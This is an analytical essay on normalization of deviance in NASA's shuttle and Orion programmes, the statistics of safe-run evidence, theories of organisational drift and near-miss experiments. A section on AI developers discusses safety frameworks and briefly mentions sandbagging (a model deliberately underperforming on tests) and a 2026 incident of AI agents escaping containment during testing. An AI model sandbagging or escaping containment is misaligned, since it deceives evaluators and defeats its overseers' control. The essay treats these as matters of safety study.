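Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent review team. "This is a deviant heat shield," he told KEYT, adding that it was not the one NASA would want to give its astronauts. He nevertheless considered the risk acceptable because the model's results had closely matched both the flight data and the laboratory tests. Before the flight, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited both Olivas and Camarda to a meeting that lasted more than three hours, whereas nobody at his level had heard from Thiokol's engineers in 1986.

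Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and landed on 10 April with its four astronauts safe. Inspectors found about nine places where char had broken off the heat shield. NASA (2026) reported that this was consistent with the ground tests, and in October NASA (2026) said that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. According to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), the steeper path used as the fix cut the capsule's maximum range after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer options if the weather changed at the landing site.

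The Space Review's essay *Normalization of deviance*, published before the flight, carried a photograph of the Artemis I heat shield. If the crew had died, investigators would have found a known fault, a formal argument for flying with it, a late programme, and experts whose warnings had not stopped the launch. The mission succeeded with all of these features present, so they are not enough to explain a disaster.

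The safe landing does not prove that NASA was right, because even on Pope's most pessimistic figure the crew had a four in five chance of coming home. The fall from more than 100 damaged places to about nine is much better evidence. NASA had predicted an improvement from its explanation of the cracking, and if that explanation had been wrong, there might well have been none. Hill, who gave the safety panel's favourable verdict after the flight, had also led the independent review, so the verdict was not a fresh judgement, but the count of damaged places does not depend on his opinion.

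The Orion and O-ring reviewers acted differently after first accepting an anomaly. Thiokol also proposed a mechanism for its anomaly, but the flights continued much as before, and when damage exceeded the prediction, reviewers widened the limit. For Orion, NASA changed the flight conditions, and it plans to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III onwards. The phrase "as expected" now covers a shield that lost some char, which is a small sign that the standard is moving. If later shields keep losing char and NASA stops asking why, the case will look more like the Shuttle's foam losses. So far, Orion's anomaly has been accepted without the repetition that Vaughan's idea requires. It is also a single case that became visible because prominent people argued about it, so it can't be used to estimate how many accepted anomalies are harmless.

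### Four conditions at AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building advanced AI are in the position NASA was in before the Challenger disaster. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and operators misread the state of the reactor, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, in which flight software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. From these cases they draw four conditions that they say all now exist in AI development.

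| Condition | In the earlier disasters | Claimed parallel at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule; Boeing's race with Airbus | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and releases without incident count as evidence that the next model is safe |
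| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally and did not report them | Safety teams work apart from product teams and may lack the authority to change a release |
| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the US aviation regulator | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The oversight parallel is the strongest because anyone can check the arrangement it describes. A company that sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them has a reason to judge generously, even if everyone involved is honest. But "weakened" is an odd word for oversight of AI. The US aviation regulator gave up some of its independence, whereas outside oversight of AI is new, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call it embryonic.

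The evidence for the other three conditions is thinner. They write that people urging caution at AI companies now have to prove their case, and call this reversal "structurally identical" to NASA's. The works they cite for this include a 2014 book about future superintelligence and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, both too early to document how today's companies decide to release a model. For the O-rings, by contrast, there are charts in which engineers cited an earlier safe flight as a reason to fly again. Comparable evidence would be a release document that cited the previous model's clean record as a reason to relax a test, and the paper does not quote one.

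The evidence cited for structural secrecy comes partly from safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly criticised them, such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI in 2024. These accounts deserve attention because insiders wrote them before any disaster. But they are selected in much the same way as the accident files, since researchers who are content with a company's safety work rarely resign and speak publicly about it.

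A more basic difficulty is that normalization of deviance requires an existing standard. NASA had a written expectation that hot gas would not touch the O-rings and a written rule against debris. AI development has few settled standards, and Barkett and colleagues say that practices which would look deviant in a mature industry "simply become the standard". That may be dangerous, but an industry that never had a limit has not drifted from it, and the remedy would be to set one.

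Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their comparison. They say that the full record of normalization exists only after a failure, so they cannot offer conclusive evidence. The same facts, including the departures and the changes in company policy, could also reflect organisations learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure an O-ring after a flight, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system works. AI developers also know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and some of them publish a great deal about it. The paper mentions a 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped containment during testing, but such an incident shows that a system was dangerous, not whether standards had slipped beforehand.

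### Learning or drift in safety policies

The most useful part of the paper is a test for drifting standards that can be applied without waiting for a disaster. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will look for in its models and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. These frameworks are the nearest thing AI has to NASA's written requirements, and companies revise them. Barkett and colleagues argue that if a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and make its thresholds clearer or stricter. If its standards are drifting, the revisions should follow competitors' moves, make the wording more permissive, and entrench clauses that make allowance for competition.

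OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023. The second version, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

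The clause fits the drift reading well. It is triggered by a rival's behaviour, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite the others to justify lowering its standard, and the shared standard could fall gradually, with a written reason for every step. The condition about staying ahead of the other developer would slow this down, but it ties OpenAI's standard to the least careful company in the field.

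The revision can also reasonably be read as learning. Safeguards on one model prevent less harm once a similar model is available without them, so the rival's release does change the risk. The developer also stated the rule in advance and promised to announce its use, whereas NASA widened its experience base in the wording of charts that few people outside the booster project read. The same revision added areas of research that look like a response to new safety findings, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

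The test is therefore inconclusive here. It covers only one revision, which contains changes of both kinds. More importantly, a competitor's release can be both a competitive event and a source of safety information, so its date cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A fairer test would cover many revisions from several companies. People who do not know the dates would judge whether each changed clause is stricter or looser, and only then would someone match the changes to events. Even that test would miss a company that leaves its framework unchanged but interprets it more loosely, as NASA did with its rule against debris.

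Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing former employees' accounts with the dates of these revisions. They read several of those accounts as describing standards that eroded as one release after another passed without visible harm, which is close to the sequence Vaughan described. If independent accounts matched one another and the timing of the changes, the case for drift would be stronger.

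The opinions of current employees would be harder to interpret. If many of a company's staff believed that its strongest model was too dangerous to release, that would count against the idea that the company had normalized the risk, because in Vaughan's account the people closest to a danger gradually stop seeing it as one. It would count less against Perrow's explanation, in which managers can overrule alarmed engineers, as they overruled Boisjoly. If the company released the model anyway, its written reason would be more informative, because it could show whether staff had found and fixed the problem or the company was relying on the last model having caused no trouble.

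## What a run of safe outcomes can prove

NASA's reviewers repeatedly treated earlier safe flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. Those flights were evidence, but simple probability shows that the 24 before Challenger ruled out only an extremely dangerous shuttle and gave little basis for telling a fairly dangerous one from a very safe one.

### The 24 flights before Challenger

Suppose that each flight has the same chance p of disaster and that flights do not affect one another. The chance of n safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often turn this into a 95 per cent upper bound, meaning the risk at which a clean run of that length would happen only one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

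p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for long runs is roughly 3/n.

| Safe trials in a row | Upper bound on the risk per trial | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 112 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 298 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

After 24 safe flights, a risk of nearly 12 per cent per flight was still possible. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

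The flight record could not settle this disagreement. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or 79 per cent. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, the chance was almost 100 per cent. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of the managers' figure. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have given the managers' figure a 56 per cent chance after the twenty-fourth. A ratio of 20 would have required about 300 safe flights. After Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth flight, the full record favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1.

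Feynman started from a longer record than the shuttle's own. The officer responsible for range safety had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed. Leaving out early design errors, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature rocket, and that special care might get it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. At 1 in 50 per booster, the shuttle had about a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 safe flights, so its record was quite compatible with boosters no safer than other mature solid-fuel rockets.

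NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. With people aboard, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also noticed that NASA cited its own history of success after refusing to estimate reliability from history.

His strongest argument was that the safe flights were not all alike. A shuttle with a risk of 1 in 100,000 should produce a long string of uneventful flights, while a riskier one should produce troubles and near failures. Fourteen of the 24 flights had come back with heat or gas damage to the O-rings. Counting those 14 simply as successes ignored the most useful information in the record.

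The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same. NASA had changed the putty, the motors and the leak-check pressure during those 24 flights, so the bound applies at best to the average risk across them. No shuttle had launched with its joints near 31°F, the temperature predicted for Challenger, so the earlier flights could not rule out any level of risk at that temperature, even 100 per cent.

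### Counting the right trials

According to the slides for the STS-113 readiness review in 2002, foam loss had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Treating those flights as 112 trials gives an upper bound of 2.6 per cent on the chance of disaster per flight. But only a flight that loses a large piece of foam tests whether the orbiter can survive losing one. The slides listed only three known losses from the bipod ramp, and three survivals give an upper bound of about 63 per cent on the chance of disaster per loss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that there had been six known losses before Columbia's last flight, which would have lowered the bound only to 39 per cent.

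Even those six were not equivalent tests. The piece missing after STS-62 measured about one inch by three. The piece that came off STS-112 was 240 cubic inches, and the one that struck Columbia was about five times that volume.

A defender of the slides could answer that foam must also have come off on flights without good pictures, so the orbiter had survived more foam losses. At a loss rate of 10 per cent, 112 flights would include about eleven foam losses, and the upper bound on the risk from each would fall to about 24 per cent. But managers could not use this argument while also claiming that foam losses were rare. More frequent losses would be better evidence that the orbiter could survive them, and they would also expose it to the risk more often.

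The board calculated its 10 per cent by counting only flights where cameras could have shown a loss. It found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 such flights, including Columbia's last. With so few losses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 19 per cent. At the time of the STS-113 review, NASA knew of four losses, or about 6 per cent of the 71 earlier flights with usable pictures.

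The board had several objections to the safety office's estimate of a 99 per cent chance that the foam would stay on:

- The office looked at only 61 flights, starting after the previous known loss. This guaranteed that its sample began with a long clean run and left out the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50.
- It treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, although no one had ever seen the right one lose foam.
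- It counted flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss.

One loss among the 122 ramps on 61 flights gives a success rate of just over 99 per cent, which is probably how the office got its figure. Each choice made the risk look smaller, and the estimate also left out the most important question, what would happen if the foam did come off.

Columbia had flown five of the seven missions with known losses, which seemed an unlikely coincidence. The board attributed this mainly to differences in camera coverage, because pictures showed the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. That explains part of the pattern, but among the flights with pictures, Columbia still had losses on 5 of 26, compared with 2 of 47 for the other orbiters. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20, so coincidence remains a reasonable explanation,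 though not an obvious one.

The O-rings could likewise look safe or dangerous depending on whether erosion was counted per joint or per flight. A chart in NASA's record of the hearings showed erosion in 6 of 171 field joints, or 3.5 per cent. Each shuttle had six field joints, so at that rate about 19 per cent of flights would have erosion in at least one. The chart also showed erosion in 16 of 57 nozzle joints. Each shuttle had two of these, so at that rate about half of all flights would have erosion in at least one. A crew is exposed to every joint at once, so the rate per flight is the one that matters to them.

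### Temperature and the missing flights

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared temperature only across the seven flights with damaged field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Flights at both ends of the range had more than one damaged ring, so a plot of the seven had a rough U shape with no clear trend. The high point on the warm side was a single flight, 61-A, according to Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo. Cherry wondered whether people would have read the plot correctly if that flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

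The undamaged flights contained most of the information about temperature, but managers had left them out because they thought those flights contained none. The table groups the 23 flights listed by Simonoff (1999), who omitted one flight because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 100% |
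| 66 to 70°F | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 72 to 81°F | 9 | 1 | 11% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been 1 in 253. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it is easy to pick the most favourable temperature cutoff after seeing the data. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also went slightly too far when it said that damage was almost certain below 65°F, because four damaged flights out of four are compatible with a chance of damage as low as 47 per cent, by the same formula used for a run of successes.

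A statistical model can use all the temperatures without choosing a dividing line. A 1988 appendix, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change as a condition changes. For joints checked at 200 pounds per square inch, it found

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the chance of erosion in a single field joint and t is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 75°F this gives about 1 per cent. At 53°F it gives 33 per cent, or two joints out of six, which is what inspectors found after flight 51-C. At 31°F it gives 95 per cent. The 90 per cent confidence interval for that last figure runs from 50 to 100 per cent, because the model had to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest flight. The analysis found no significant effect of leak-check pressure on the field joints, so it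 did not support the idea that the higher test pressure explained their erosion.

Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, so the appendix used the joints that had eroded to estimate the chance of further damage. Hot gas had got past 7 of 24 eroded primary rings, and in 2 of those 7 cases it had also damaged the secondary ring. Multiplying these figures gives about an 8 per cent chance, for each joint at 31°F, that hot gas would reach and damage the secondary ring. The appendix could not estimate from the flight record how often a damaged secondary ring would fail, because none had. An engineer had to supply that number by judgement, and Boisjoly's "jump ball" would have entered the calculation here.

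In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent. These figures depend on extrapolation and on assumptions about the backup ring, so the comparison is more reliable than either number.

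At a risk of 13 per cent, the shuttle would probably have survived. The managers could then have cited a twenty-fifth safe flight, at a record low temperature, the next time someone worried about the cold.

### A limit that only rises

Robert Hotz, a member of the Challenger commission, raised this problem with Mulloy at a hearing. As experience of erosion grew, Hotz said, "your criteria for, say, flight went up too". Mulloy asked whether he meant the case where the primary ring had not sealed. Hotz said he did, and Mulloy agreed.

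Suppose reviewers accept any damage up to L, the worst that the shuttle has survived. If the next flight returns with damage x, the new limit is the larger of L and x, so the limit can rise but never fall. It also can't stop a launch, because any damage the shuttle survives is either within the limit or raises it, and only damage that destroys the shuttle would show that the limit was too high. The experience base contains only damage that was survived, because NASA could not inspect the boosters after a disaster and then approve another flight on that basis.

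If reviewers set the limit at the worst damage seen so far, it will rise even if the hazard is not getting worse. Suppose the depth of damage varies randomly from flight to flight, with the same probabilities each time. The chance that the nth flight has the worst damage so far is 1/n, because any of the n flights is equally likely to be the worst. Over 24 flights, reviewers should expect to raise the limit between two and three times after first setting it. On the twenty-fifth flight, the chance of another increase is only 4 per cent. The limit then looks settled, although reviewers have learned nothing about how bad the next record might be.

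The nozzle joints fit this model well. Their deepest burn rose from 0.039 inch to 0.046, then to 0.068, and then to 0.171 on flight 51-B. A burn of 0.075 inch was then accepted as familiar. *The Space Shuttle Challenger Explosion in 1986* (Reiman, 2016) reports Steven Feldman's different view that reviewers left the 51-B burn out of the experience base because they blamed it on a badly installed ring. But without that burn, 0.075 inch would have been outside earlier experience, and Mulloy told Level I that it was inside.

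The field joints fit this pattern less well. Their deepest burn before Challenger was also their first, 0.053 inch on STS-2, so the limit on depth never moved. But reviewers came to accept different kinds of damage, which a single number for depth could not capture.

A limit based on a calculation can fall, as Thiokol's limit did when the company revised its model. But Feynman showed that this model was much less certain than the reviews implied. Thiokol had assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, a figure chosen to fit data from a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted line and others half as high, so erosion of twice the predicted 0.090 inch would not have been surprising. That would be 0.180 inch, far beyond the 0.095 inch Thiokol had first tested.

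Feynman objected just as strongly to a claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". The claim was based on the rings having burned only a third as deep as it took to make them fail in a test. Engineers normally use the term for spare strength in a part that is working as designed. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor at all.

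Reviewers can also move a limit by redefining failure. Feynman found this in the certification of the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had apparently started with the US aviation regulator's rule, which required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time to be certified, and then applied it to separate components. When blades cracked, NASA dropped the factor of two and limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which it had found the earliest cracks. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, although two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. They also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that they might be right, since cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors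 to catch them, but he asked how well anyone knew that.

NASA's reporting rules made a rising limit harder to notice. Under what Reiman, following Vaughan, calls the Delta review concept, project managers had to tell the top two levels of review about changes from what they had previously understood or done. A problem that kept recurring within the limit did not count as a change, so each time the limit rose, senior officials could expect to hear about fewer problems.

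### Theories of drift

The arithmetic explains why safe outcomes are weak evidence, but not why organisations keep relying on them. Several researchers besides Vaughan have offered explanations, which differ on what gradually changes in these organisations.

The British sociologist Barry Turner traced disasters to beliefs that had fallen out of step with the world. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three British disasters. He found rigid institutional beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real danger. He later used the term "incubation" for the period in which such warnings build up. The shuttle's heat-shield tiles and main engines were plausible decoys, since engineers in the 1970s worried about them most.

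Turner's work, like the accident studies from other industries, started from disasters. If organisations that never had a disaster turned out to have as many rigid beliefs and ignored complaints, incubation would describe ordinary working life and explain little. There is also no rule for when an incubation period begins. A historian of the booster joint could start with the 1977 test, the choice of Thiokol in 1973 or the budget that shaped the whole shuttle.

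Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argued in *Challenger* that engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals, and that both try to learn from experience. Repeated success persuades them that the system has some margin to spare, so they adjust it a little at a time. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning, and argued that it lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious goes wrong.

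A programme that kept adjusting its system for years while its failures became rarer would be evidence against this theory. Feynman's figures for the main engines suggest something like that. Of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 came in the first half and three in the second, even though NASA was loosening the rules for certifying the blades. Engineers were learning to fix faults while reviewers were learning to tolerate them. Whether the engines became safer overall depends on which effect was larger, and the theory gives no way to predict that.

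Some field evidence supports the cycle that fine-tuning implies. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research in which serious errors pushed firms towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation. The effect faded over time, and other priorities led to new errors. NASA followed a similar pattern between 1986 and 2003. The research also suggests that drift can reverse, which any theory that treats it as one-way has to explain.

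The most influential account comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictured people working inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives people more work than they can cope with, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers push people away from the first boundary and fatigue pushes them away from the second, so over time they tend to move towards the third. This can happen without anyone being reckless, and people may not know where the third boundary is until they cross it. Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, adds that, for Rasmussen, nobody ever follows rules to the letter, so an investigator can always find a broken rule after an accident and call it the cause.

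An organisation that stayed well clear of the boundary under strong pressure would count against Rasmussen's account. NASA did so when it grounded its fleet in the summer of 2002 despite its schedule. Rasmussen could reply that people resist the pressure when they can see the danger, and that his account is about dangers they can't see. This is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test, because researchers usually locate an invisible boundary only after an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift he described. Because the simulation was built on his assumptions, it shows that they lead to his conclusion but cannot show that they hold in real organisations.

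Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied a different kind of drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook argued that separate units had gradually adapted written procedures to suit their own work, a process he called practical drift. This did little harm until the units suddenly had to work together, when each assumed that the others were following the original rules. Unlike Vaughan's version, practical drift should leave a gap between the written rules and daily practice that an auditor can find. If records from before an accident showed that every unit was following the written rules, practical drift could not explain it. In Vaughan's account, the O-ring decisions did follow the written rules. Ham's team missed daily meetings, so it fits Snook's account better.

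Sidney Dekker drew many of these ideas together in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He argued that accidents in complex systems grow out of normal work, through small steps that each seem sensible to people short of money and time. One of his main examples is the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000, in which a worn screw in the tail failed after the airline had lengthened the time between greasings in several modest steps. A disaster that followed from one large, obviously dangerous decision would not fit the theory, but Dekker's account is still the hardest of these to refute, because a writer who knows the ending can divide almost any history into small steps. To test it fairly, researchers would have to identify which organisations are drifting and which are not before anything goes wrong, then compare how many accidents each group has.

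## Experiments on near misses and gradual change

Experiments can change one cause while holding the others constant, which case histories cannot do. Nobody has reproduced the whole process of normalization in a laboratory, but psychologists have tested some of its steps, including how people judge near misses.

### Lucky escapes

Suppose a tired driver falls asleep, drifts across the oncoming lane and wakes up on the verge, unhurt because the road was empty. She can conclude that she copes well with driving tired, or that she would be dead if a lorry had been coming. The facts fit both conclusions, but only the second is likely to stop her from driving tired again.

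Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes, and so feel safer after them. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure, even though only chance separates a near miss from a failure.

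In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on how often a failure occurred, and gave one group an extra paragraph describing a near miss. That group was more willing to choose the riskier option. They attributed this to the near miss lowering the danger people felt, as distinct from the danger they could calculate.

Nobody could give the shuttle's managers a reliable figure for the risk of O-ring failure, so they were entitled to learn a little from each safe flight. Participants in this experiment had failure data that already gave the risk, so one lucky escape added almost nothing, and the extra confidence was an error unless they had some reason to distrust the data. The experiment suggests that people take more reassurance from survival than it justifies, but it doesn't show how much of NASA's reassurance was excessive.

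In a 2012 paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked when a near miss makes people bolder and when it makes them more careful. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to protect themselves. Researchers often call these readings resilience and vulnerability, respectively. Schneier (2015) quoted the paper on his security blog in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

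Both readings appear in the shuttle record. The commander of STS-27R gave a vulnerability reading when he said the plate under the missing tile might have saved the orbiter. Jerry Smelser's case for launching STS-113 was a resilience reading. Mulloy's response to flight 51-B mixed the two, combining a stricter leak check with an argument for tolerating damage to the secondary ring.

In the experiments, the experimenter decided what counted as a near miss and told the participants, a step that real reviews often lack. At NASA, people first had to recognise the event as a near miss, and someone who sees the damage as a routine maintenance issue may never choose between the two readings.

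### Small steps and one large jump

NASA moved its limits in steps, which raises the question of whether people accept a large departure more readily when it happens gradually. The best-known experiment on this question seemed to give a clear answer, but one of its two authors no longer believes the result.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, paid people to check other people's estimates of the money in a jar of pennies. In the first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at 16 photographs of jars that held about $10 each, with an estimate below each photograph. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they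 also reached $14, so both groups judged identical estimates from round 11 onwards.

The rewards imitated those of an auditor who wants to please a client but fears an inspection. Approvers earned 4 per cent of each estimate they accepted, so approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents. The computer checked estimates one time in ten and fined the approver $5 if the estimate was more than 10 per cent wrong, so approving such an estimate carried an expected fine of 50 cents. Knowingly approving a false estimate therefore earned only a few cents on average.

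In the last six rounds, people who had seen the estimates creep upwards approved 52 per cent of them, against 24 per cent for those who had seen the jump. That is a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Three more studies repeated the comparison, some with different rewards:

| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after jump |
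|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for higher estimates, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman also argued that people partly failed to notice the change. In the third study, the gradual group took 5.6 seconds per decision, compared with 7.4 for the other group. The gradual group was also less likely to turn word fragments such as "F R _ _ _" into words about dishonesty, such as "fraud". In the second study, participants stopped approving estimates after round 12 and made their own, which averaged $11.14 per jar in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other. The gradual group had apparently come to believe part of the exaggeration, although a higher guess also earned them more if it was within 10 per cent of the truth.

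In February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors reported on their work with her, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

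The Atlantic reported that Harvard had already investigated Gino over four other papers and concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". She has denied wrongdoing. GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports that she became the first Harvard faculty member to lose tenure.

Harvard's finding did not cover the 2009 paper, and one failed replication does not prove that small steps make no difference. But the original samples were small, and nobody can now check the results against the raw data, so the figures in the table should carry very little weight. A later attempt to replicate another study by Gino and Bazerman, written with Shu, also failed. In the 2010 original, chance outcomes influenced how ethical people thought a decision was, but the preregistered test in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman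 (2010, Study 2)* found no such effect. This is a mild warning for the near-miss research, which also assumes that people judge a decision by its outcome, although Dillon and Tinsley asked people to rate a manager rather than the ethics of a choice.

Other researchers have studied gradual change in people's own misconduct, with conflicting results. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues in which getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify more serious ones. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that people who faced a large temptation abruptly behaved better than people who worked up to it. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they could do so immediately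 than when they had started with minor corruption.

These studies are less like a readiness review anyway, because someone who takes a bribe knows it is a bribe, while Thiokol's engineers thought they were assessing a seal. There is now very little experimental evidence either way on whether NASA's reviewers would have rejected the same damage if it had all come at once.

### When anomalies become common

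Other researchers have tested whether people's idea of a problem changes with how often they meet it. The initial result seems to contradict normalization. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, cutting them from half of the dots to 6 per cent. Those participants widened the category, calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

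People still widened the category when Levari and colleagues told them in advance that blue dots would become less common, and when they were instructed to answer consistently. A $10 bonus for the most consistent participants reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect also extended to complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threats. In the study closest to a review board's work, participants judged 240 proposals for scientific research, and as unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

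If NASA's reviewers had behaved like the people judging dots, they would have become stricter whenever the shuttle had a run of clean flights. The foam record comes close to testing this, because engineers reduced the shedding after STS-87. Reviewers whose idea of a problem had widened would then have started to worry about smaller losses, but NASA accepted a return to the earlier level of shedding. This is only one case, and NASA's reviewers had a numerical baseline for comparison, which the people judging dots did not.

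But anomalies on the shuttle mostly became more common. In their fifth study, Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots shown to 22 students from 6 per cent to 50, and the students became less likely to call borderline dots blue. If the same effect held for the boosters, borderline damage would have looked less and less like an anomaly as erosion became frequent. That fits Vaughan's account well, but applying a result about coloured dots to booster damage is a large extrapolation, and Levari and colleagues did not test an increase with faces or research proposals.

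Their fourth study found a change of standard that did not depend on gradualness, which complicates the idea that small steps have a special effect. Blue dots became rare gradually for some people and abruptly for others, and the two groups' standards shifted by about the same amount. This does not directly conflict with the penny-jar experiments, because those changed the size of an exaggeration and this study changed how often the dots appeared.

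One explanation is that people judge each case by its place among the cases they have recently seen. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes one such theory, range-frequency theory, in which a judgement depends on where something falls between the lowest and highest examples and on how it ranks among them. A single extreme case should then make moderate ones seem milder. After the deep burn on flight 51-B, "within experience base" might therefore have felt like the right description of the shallower burn on 61-A, though the people who wrote that phrase had also written the rule that made it correct.

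Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect appears when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's, so prior beliefs seem to matter. They also trained a small neural network on a similar sequence, and it favoured the common category, the opposite of what Levari's participants did. The network learned from correct labels, which the participants never received, and research on people suggests that this difference is important.

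### When disasters are rare

Airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that are rarely present. In laboratory searches, people miss many more targets when targets are rare. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the miss rate can rise from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent when only the frequency of targets changes.

Researchers distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. A radiologist with good sensitivity will still miss tumours if her criterion is too strict.

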